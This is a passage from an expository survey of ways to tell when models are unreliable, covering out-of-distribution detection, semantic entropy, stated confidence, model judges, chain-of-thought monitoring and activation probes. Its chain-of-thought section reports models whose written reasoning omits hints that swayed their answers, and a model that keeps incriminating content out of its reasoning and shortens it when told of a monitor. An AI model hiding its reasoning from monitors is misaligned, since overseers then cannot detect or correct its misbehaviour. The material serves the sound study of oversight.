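| CIFAR-100, with house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| House numbers, with new digits | 14.7% | 12.4% |
| House numbers, with CIFAR-10 images | 5.3% | 4.9% |

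Maximum softmax probability did better in all four tests without new classes, while Mahalanobis distance did better in three of the five with them. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method they tested beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, and that OOD methods have an advantage mainly when new classes look very different from familiar ones. The results in the table don't fully match this pattern. Mahalanobis distance also helped with the similar-looking classes of CIFAR-10, but not with house numbers, which look nothing like the CIFAR-100 photographs.

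They also found a numerical fault that can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. When one logit is much larger than the others, a computer may round the top probability to exactly 1. Many answers then have the same confidence and can't be ranked. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, storing the numbers with 64 bits instead of the usual 32 raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. Earlier studies that found an OOD score better than softmax may therefore have compared it with a faulty baseline.

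### Can a detector learn what is new from familiar data alone?

The perfect detector in these examples doesn't exist, and there are theoretical limits on how close a real one can get. Fang, Li and colleagues set out several in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (NeurIPS 2022). Their detector sees only familiar data in training. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, as the training data grow, gets as close as we like to the best available rule for every combination of familiar and new data under consideration.

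Let α be the share of inputs that are new, and let R_in(h) and R_out(h) be the error rates of a rule h on familiar and new inputs. Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires

min_h [(1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h)] = (1 − α) min_h R_in(h) + α min_h R_out(h).

In other words, a single rule must do as well on the mixture as separate rules could on each part. If we ignore which familiar class an input belongs to, the right-hand side is zero, because accepting everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and rejecting everything makes none on new ones. The left-hand side is above zero whenever familiar and new inputs overlap. For the two bell curves centred on 0 and 2, with half the inputs new, the best rule rejects values above 1 and is wrong 16% of the time.

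An algorithm could not find this rule from the training data either, because the best rule also depends on the new inputs. With the same familiar data, the best cut-off would be 2.1 instead of 1 if only a tenth of inputs were new, and the best rule would reject low values instead of high ones if the new inputs were centred on −2.

Removing the overlap doesn't always solve the problem, because new inputs may lie in the gaps between training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that such inputs can prevent a detector from learning, even if it can use any rule and is allowed to need more data for some distributions than for others.

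They also show that learning becomes possible if every new input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example, so it never accepts a new input and rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. This detector uses the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1, applied to the inputs themselves.

However, the amount of data required can be enormous. If familiar inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and τ is 0.1, covering the cube takes at least 3.9 billion examples. Real images and their internal features occupy a much smaller part of the available space, which may be why such methods work.

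In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues extend their results to AUROC. They conclude that detection is learnable when new images clearly differ from familiar ones in both class and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. The first conclusion fits the benchmarks, where far-OOD images are generally easier to detect than near-OOD ones.

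### Do the scores measure novelty?

Guérin and Jaeger and their colleagues argue that detecting novelty is the wrong goal if the operator wants to catch errors. Li and colleagues object instead that the usual scores don't measure novelty. Scores based on logits measure how unsure the model is about which familiar class to choose, and scores based on features measure whether the input is unusual in the features the model learned for telling familiar classes apart.

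For example, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95% accuracy, and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so the two had almost the same internal features. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. All the answers for dogs were wrong, so a monitor based on this score would have missed many errors.

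Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and OOD images, which a real operator couldn't do, to find out how much information the features contain. Even this classifier failed to separate some of the images. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because a more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

In a second test, limiting the Mahalanobis distance to the most helpful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset often made detection worse on another, so helpful directions are hard to find in advance.

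A model can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Photographs with several objects have more than one reasonable label, so a model is often unsure about them even when they come from its training distribution. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, the score threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average.

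Accepting an OOD input is not always a problem, though. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Detectors using the model's uncertainty scores accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI, a different dataset for the same task. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many of these examples correctly. Li and colleagues count the accepted examples as detection failures, but an operator who cares about errors would first want to know how many answers were wrong.

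They also examine several proposed remedies:

- Outlier exposure trains the model to be unsure about a chosen set of OOD images. It improved detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy on familiar classes in changed styles by more than 10%.
- An extra class for "anything else" works if the training examples resemble what turns up later. A model trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as OOD but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
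- The uncertainty that Bayesian methods measure shrinks as familiar data accumulate. In one experiment, OOD detection got worse with more training data.
- Larger models do better, but the largest one tested, trained on images from across the internet, still left more than 5% error that the linear classifier could not remove.

An operator who wants a model to work in fog needs its answers to be unaffected by the fog, but a detector of changed style works only if the fog changes the model's features or confidence. This conflict is especially clear with outlier exposure. Li and colleagues therefore recommend deciding first whether the model should handle a given change or flag it.

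### When novelty is worth detecting

OOD detection makes most sense for new classes, where an unfamiliar input does mean a wrong answer. Guérin and colleagues accept this, and the table from FD-Shifts shows that a feature-based score can beat confidence on some new classes. OOD detection can also make sense when there is no classifier whose errors could be detected instead. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of anomaly detection, which looks for unusual cases in data that may have no labels.

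Sending novel inputs to a person can also be worthwhile when the model would answer many of them correctly. In the count of 1,000 inputs, suppose that one error is as bad as c referrals to a person. If the model answers everything, its errors are as bad as 85c referrals. Referring the 100 novel inputs leaves 45 errors, for a total of 45c + 100, which is lower if c is above 2.5. If c is 10, the total falls from 850 to 550, even though 60 of the referrals were unnecessary.

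The operator wouldn't know in advance that the model gets 60% of novel inputs right, but at c = 10 they only need to know that the figure is below 90%.

A real detector is worthwhile only at a higher cost of error. Suppose it accepts 60% of novel inputs and 95% of familiar ones, and within each group it rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. It then refers 85 inputs and catches about 18 errors, so it is worthwhile only if c is above 4.7. Referring the 85 least confident answers instead would be better if more than 18 of them were wrong.

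Operators may also have to check that a system is working in the conditions it was designed for, whether or not its answers are right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency that treats monitoring the input and monitoring the output as separate tasks. If an airline has tested a landing system only in daylight, the system may still estimate the runway's position correctly at night, but nobody has measured its error rate in those conditions.

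## How can one tell that a language model's answer is unreliable?

A classifier picks one class from a fixed list, so its confidence in an answer is a single number. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives each token a probability that depends on the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × P(s_N | s₁, …, s_N₋₁, x),

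where x is the question and s₁ to s_N are the answer's tokens.

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability that the model would write those exact words, which is different from the probability that the answer is right. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris". If it divides its probability evenly among ten such correct wordings, each gets only 10%. Long answers also tend to get lower probabilities than short ones. If every token has a probability of 90%, a three-token answer has a probability of 73% and a ten-token answer 35%. Engineers often correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, but this doesn't solve the problem of different wordings.

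### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much the meaning of the answer varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers (they used ten), changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this comparison.
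3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x).

If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace P(c | x). Suppose that ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats,

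where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10 = 2.30. Without the grouping step, ten wordings of a single fact would also give 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google search queries and school mathematics. They used six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and gave them no source passages because, with passages, the models made too few mistakes to study. For each question, they also took one answer at a low temperature, which favours the most probable tokens, and checked whether the entropy of the ten samples predicted that this answer was wrong.

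Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. The version of semantic entropy that only counts answers did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.687 and got worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Semantic entropy doesn't have this problem because it needs no training examples.

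The grouping step can go wrong. In one case, some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer. A question with several right answers, such as "Name a river in France", would also produce high entropy even if every answer were correct.

A more serious weakness is that semantic entropy misses any error that the model repeats in every sample. If a model has learned a common misconception from its training data, all ten answers may contain it, and the entropy is then zero, as it is for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only "confabulations", their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

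The AUROC measured for semantic entropy is compatible with a model repeating many of its errors in every sample. Suppose a model's right answers are always consistent, while 60% of its wrong answers vary between samples and 40% never do. Semantic entropy would separate every varying error from the right answers but do no better than chance on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. That is about the measured value, although real answers don't divide so neatly. Taking more samples would not reveal the 40% of errors that never vary. The tested models date from 2023, and newer ones may have a different mix of errors.

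### Asking the model

An operator can also ask the model whether its answer is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried this with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "True", which they call P(True). This measure avoids the problem of different wordings because the model chooses between two fixed responses.

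Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem in the same way. The largest models were well calibrated on them when the prompt listed the options by letter, but replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

P(True) could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though the models tended to assign their own answers too high a probability of being correct. It worked better when the prompt included several other answers sampled from the model. Adding solved examples to the prompt mostly improved the calibration of P(True) and did little to improve how well it ranked answers. In later tests by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, but it seemed to improve with model size.

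Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Models trained on trivia could partly predict their own success at arithmetic and programming, but the probabilities they gave for these tasks were poorly calibrated.

Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, so users have to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from 2025 and 2026 to answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and state a confidence for each. It used the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives a score of 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored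 0.105.

These scores depend on accuracy as well as on the quality of the confidence estimates. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and could have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%. Since their actual scores are almost equal, the volunteer's confidence carried more information about which answers were right.

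The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. In a chart-reading quiz reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 89%. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

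The mismatch between stated confidence and success was far larger for unsolved mathematical problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, each with an estimated probability of at least 50% that it could settle the conjecture. After they removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine (10.3%).

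Even so, the probabilities helped to rank the problems. The model settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). The AUROC was 0.714, though with only nine successes its standard error is about 0.1, and some of the nine had related proofs. The test probably also makes the model look more overconfident than it usually is, because a list of problems that the model rated as likely to be solved will tend to include those whose chances it overestimated.

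An operator with labelled cases can correct confidence percentages that are consistently too high, much as temperature scaling does for a classifier, but this won't make the percentages better at ranking answers.

A model can also decline to answer. This gives the operator less control than a stated confidence percentage, because the operator can't choose how doubtful an answer must be before the model withholds it. Refusals can also have nothing to do with uncertainty. In ConfidenceBench, most refusals were of questions asking for a particular word from a well-known text, and most of these refusals concerned copyright. The Anthropic models almost never refused and stated low confidence instead. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions, which found that training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining.

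### A second model as judge

When engineers have no correct answers to compare against, they often use another language model to check a model's answers. This second model, called a judge, is given a question with either one answer to mark as right or wrong, or two answers to compare. It can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

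Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 such questions correctly and its judge would answer 80 correctly. Both are right on 65 questions, and both are wrong on 15. Suppose also that the judge accepts an answer only when it matches its own. It then accepts the 65 answers that both get right. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the 15 questions they both get wrong, the judge also accepts nine wrong answers, and the model's estimated accuracy is 74% instead of 70%. If their wrong answers matched only a third of the time, the judge would accept five of them, and the estimate would be 70%.

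Kim and colleagues found that language models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

Adding more judges helps less than we might expect. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, their average error rate varies as much as that of

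n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on two collections of answer pairs, where each judge had to pick the better answer. The frontier judges in the three-judge group were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The mixed group combined them with three Gemini models and five small open-weight models.

| Collection and judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
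|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 5 open-weight | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| RewardBench, 3 frontier | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| RewardBench, 11 mixed | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 5 open-weight | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 3 frontier | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 11 mixed | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, the three frontier judges made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each judge is wrong on 8% of pairs, two independent judges would both be wrong on 0.6% of them, while two frontier judges would both be wrong on about 5%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the frontier judges' majority vote was less accurate than the average single judge. The mixed group had the most accurate majority vote there, but on RewardBench its weaker judges reduced the vote's accuracy.

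Wrong labels could explain some of the correlation between judges' errors. When a label is wrong, every judge that picks the better answer counts as making an error. If 4% of labels were wrong, and each judge independently picked the worse answer in 4% of pairs, the measured correlation would be 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among their open-weight judges. But those judges disagreed with more than a third of the labels, so a few wrong labels would matter much less for them than for the frontier judges.

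*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that language models' errors correlated with those of a different type of judge. It lists disagreement among the human raters as one of several possible causes that its data can't separate.

### What repeated judgements cannot settle

Engineers can also run one judge several times on the same answer, but the repeats may add little information. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgements from seven open-weight models, with ten judgements per answer. On a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten repeats gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgements. They estimate that even an unlimited number of repeats would give less information than two independent judgements.

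Statisticians have methods for estimating a judge's error rates from repeated judgements without labels. These methods identify two groups of answers, one that the judge usually accepts and one that it usually rejects. But the judgements can't show which group contains the right answers. The table gives two possibilities that an operator couldn't tell apart.

| | Useful judge | Judge worse than chance |
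|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 60% | 40% |
| Judge accepts right answers | 90% of the time | 20% of the time |
| Judge accepts wrong answers | 20% of the time | 90% of the time |

In both cases, the judge has a 90% chance of accepting each of 60% of the answers and a 20% chance of accepting each of the other 40%. The counts have the same distribution however often the operator repeats the judgements, so repeating them can't distinguish the two states.

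Analysts usually assume that a model judging another model's answers accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Zhang and Martinez found that this assumption can fail. They withheld the reference answers on a harder benchmark, so each judge had to work out the solution itself, and all seven judges accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Operators who monitor live answers usually have no reference answers either. However, these judges had at most 32 billion parameters and most ran without extended reasoning, so stronger judges may do better.

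Labelling a few answers can show which group is which. Zhang and Martinez fitted their model to 42 combinations of judge, prompt and benchmark, with and without labels for 10% of the answers. Labels reduced the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 27.3 to 4.0 percentage points in the seven cases where the assumption failed, and from 12.2 to 2.7 points in the other 35. Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled samples to contain right and wrong answers in roughly their true proportions, so randomly chosen labels would help somewhat less.

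The labels did not help identify which of the remaining answers were right. In the seven cases, the AUROC for ranking individual answers was 0.37 without labels and 0.41 with them, still worse than guessing. In the other 35, it fell from 0.81 to 0.75 with labels, partly because small labelled samples sometimes led the model to reverse the ranking. An operator who only wants the overall error rate can use the same labels for prediction-powered inference, without modelling how the judge errs.

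### Does written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can check it for false premises or missing steps. But the written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These are old models, and using a hint takes little reasoning, so the models may not have needed to write anything about it. The result may also depend on the form of the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of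 Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) finds that where and how a prompt gives a cue affects how faithful the reasoning is.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect a problem. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for testing the two properties separately. Written reasoning that leaves out part of that process may still contain the arithmetic slip that made an answer wrong. A reader may also find no fault in faithful reasoning if the model relied on a false belief about the world.

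Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give five conditions for using written reasoning to detect harmful behaviour:

- The model writes its reasoning down and needs to do so for complex tasks.
- People can read the text.
- The text matches the computation.
- The monitor catches harmful behaviour that appears in the text.
- The monitor does better with the text than with the model's actions alone.

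An operator can test the last condition by running the same monitor with and without the reasoning. If the monitor catches 70 of 100 known failures with the reasoning and 65 without it, at the same false-alarm rate, the reasoning adds only five detections. The same comparison works for wrong answers if the operator has labels for them.

Recent models have made written reasoning less useful to monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack reported that the system card, the technical report OpenAI published with the model, describes monitorability as "significantly lower" for most lengths of output. Gizmodo also quotes the card's finding that, in one evaluation,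 telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests that instructed Astra to avoid detection. These tests show what the model can do when told to evade a monitor, but they are weaker evidence of how often its reasoning misleads one in ordinary use. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

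OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depend partly on the written reasoning, the lower count could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that its reasoning contained less evidence for the monitor to use. Checking a sample of the unflagged tasks by another method would help to show which explanation is right.

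Google DeepMind has also said that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than earlier ones, though it says the model's reasoning remains legible and informative. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish and found that none reports a measurement for all five conditions. The companies mostly rely on private tests they designed themselves, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or tell whose models are easier to monitor.

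## What do a network's internal activations reveal about its errors?

An operator who has a model's weights can examine its internal activations as well as its written reasoning. The two main methods are to raise an alarm when the activations differ from those seen in training, and to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the activations that accompany errors.

### Alarms for unseen activations

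Engineers first built such monitors for image classifiers. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded a string of ones and zeros for each image, showing which neurons in a layer near the output were on (above zero) or off. For each class, their monitor stores the strings from every training image that the network classified correctly. In deployment, it raises an alarm if a new image's string is not in the set for the predicted class. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive by also accepting strings that differ from a stored one in one or two positions.

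The table shows the results for MNIST digits, with counts calculated from the published percentages for 10,000 test images. The network misclassified 119 of the images.

| Differences allowed | Alarms | Errors among the alarms | Share of the 119 errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 766 | 82 (11%) | 69% |
| One neuron | 201 | 44 (22%) | 37% |
| Two neurons | 60 | 19 (32%) | 16% |

When the monitor is more tolerant, its alarms are more often correct, but it misses most of the network's errors. On photographs of stop signs, 54.5% of the alarms at the most tolerant setting coincided with an error by the network. If the sample was 240 images, which is consistent with the published percentages, that would be six of eleven alarms.

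In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) record the range of each neuron's values instead. In their small worked example, one class's training inputs give values from 0 to 0.04 for one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for another. These ranges form a box, and a new input with values of 0.02 and 0.45 falls outside it. For a tighter fit, they divide each class's training images into clusters and give each cluster its own box. The check takes less than a millisecond per image. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) generalises both designs by recording which of several intervals each neuron's value falls in.

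An alarm from either monitor means that no correctly classified training image produced that pattern or value. The answer may still be right, as it was for 89% of the strictest alarms on MNIST. Henzinger and colleagues prove that an alarm means a wrong answer if the boxes cover every possible input from the known classes, but an operator can't confirm that they do. The traffic-sign data had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to come close to that coverage, so the researchers enlarged those boxes by 10%.

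The absence of a warning from the monitor is even weaker evidence. If two neurons always had equal values between 0 and 1 in training, the box also accepts 0 for one and 1 for the other, a combination that never occurred. Novel inputs can also produce familiar activations, as happened with the dogs, for which a network had almost the same features as for cats. This kind of monitor also couldn't detect the taxi recession, because the inputs don't change.

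### Training a probe

Training a probe requires examples of the model's errors. For a language model, the usual procedure is:

1. Ask the model many questions with known answers, and label each of its answers right or wrong.
2. Record the activations at one layer and one token as a list of numbers, h.
3. Fit weights w and an offset b so that p = σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for wrong answers and close to 0 for right ones, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
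4. Test the probe on other questions, preferably about new topics.

If a layer had only two activations, h = (1.5, 0.5), with weights of (2, −1) and an offset of −1, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p would be 82%. Real models have thousands of activations per layer. Engineers can take h after the model finishes its answer or, as in one setting of *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), before the model starts answering.

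How well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on ten datasets. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", "Hartford" is the part that makes the answer right or wrong. A probe at the last token of that part did better than one at the end of the whole reply. The table shows AUROCs for two of the models. The second column gives the best result from token probabilities, raw output scores or P(True).

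| Model and task | Best without a probe | Probe before the answer | Probe at the end of the reply | Probe at the exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, pronouns | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3, pronouns | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

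Finding the exact answer in a long reply takes a further call to a language model, which reduces the saving over other methods.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train a probe without known answers. They sample ten answers to each training question, compute the semantic entropy, and fit the probe to predict whether the entropy is high or low from the model's activations for a single answer. When they added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training included no such passages.

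Like semantic entropy, such a probe should miss errors that the model repeats in every sample. Error probes may also have trouble with these. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns in the answers. The probes recognised questions with more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where at least half of the samples gave the same wrong answer. These probes had to separate one pattern from all the others rather than right answers from wrong ones, so these scores don't measure how many repeated errors an ordinary error probe would miss.

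### Invented names in long answers

A long reply may contain dozens of facts, so one score for the whole reply is not much help. To detect invented names, dates and citations, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) score every token as the model writes it in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name or date in thousands of replies. They give each name, date or citation the highest score of any of its tokens, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

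On long replies from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Training small additions to the network's layers (LoRA adapters) along with the probe raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. On medical questions that the training data didn't cover, the linear probe scored 0.87 and the probe with LoRA adapters scored 0.91. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, however, the entropy of its token probabilities did slightly better than the linear probe on trivia, at 0.94 against 0.92.

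Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 raises many false alarms. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real entities, the better probe flagged 72% of invented ones. In a set of replies with 100 invented and 900 real entities, it would therefore raise 72 correct alarms and 90 false ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a score passed a threshold. This substantially reduced errors but also lost about half the right answers, a tradeoff they consider impractical.

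The labels are noisy. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. If those rates held for the same 1,000 entities, the procedure would label 81 invented entities and 142 real ones as invented, so nearly two-thirds of the "invented" labels would be wrong. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. Because the same procedure labelled the training and test data, a probe could also score higher by learning the procedure's systematic errors.

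### Does a probe still work on new topics?

Deployed models get questions that the probe's training data didn't cover. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, but few did better than the model's raw output scores, which require no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues also counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that the signal was there but reversed. An operator without labels for the new topic wouldn't know to reverse it.

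Semantic entropy probes transferred to new tasks better than correctness probes did. On familiar tasks, the two differed by less than three points of AUROC on average. On tasks left out of training, semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model. They still didn't match semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

Later studies have found that transfer can fail badly even when a probe is nearly perfect on its own topic:

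- In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on their own data. Probes for five kinds of true and false statements worked on one another, but one trained on a certain kind of lying scored about 0.28 on them, so it ranked most pairs backwards.
- *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 when probes for eight models moved from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to three other datasets.
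- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with always guessing the more common outcome. On average, a Llama probe was 18.9 points better on its own dataset and 15.2 points better on others. Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than that guess on other datasets.

When a probe trained on one topic fails on another, the activations for the new topic often still contain a usable signal, but in a different direction. In *The Confidence Manifold*, a probe trained on TruthfulQA scored only 0.18 to 0.47 on another dataset, while a probe trained on that dataset reached 0.99. The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular. Training on several datasets together raised transfer by 23 to 42 points for three of the models. Operators should therefore collect labels from a range of topics and hold some topics out for testing.

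Small changes in wording can also make probes fail. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on the same kind of statement with "not" added. Probes from the early layers classified nearly all the true statements as false and the false ones as true. A probe that detected only whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would fail this way. Probes from the middle layers handled negation much better. For medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a change of dataset made probes perform worse, while a change between formal and informal language mostly didn't.

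All these results come from open-weight models. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, dates from 2024, so probes may transfer better or worse in the leading models of 2026.

### Does the network represent that it is wrong?

A probe that predicts errors may have learned only which topics the model is bad at, so its success doesn't show that the network represents its own answer as wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions with 90% accuracy and 100 medical questions with 40% accuracy. A probe that recognises only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.77, although within either topic it would do no better than guessing. Kossen and colleagues suspect something similar in one of their datasets, which contains many yes-or-no questions. Such questions allow few answers with different meanings, so a probe could predict low entropy just by recognising the form of the question.

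One way to check whether probes rely on surface wording is to train a classifier on the words alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) did this for well-known datasets of true and false statements, and on most of them the classifier scored close to chance. Probes that do well on those datasets must therefore use something more than surface wording.

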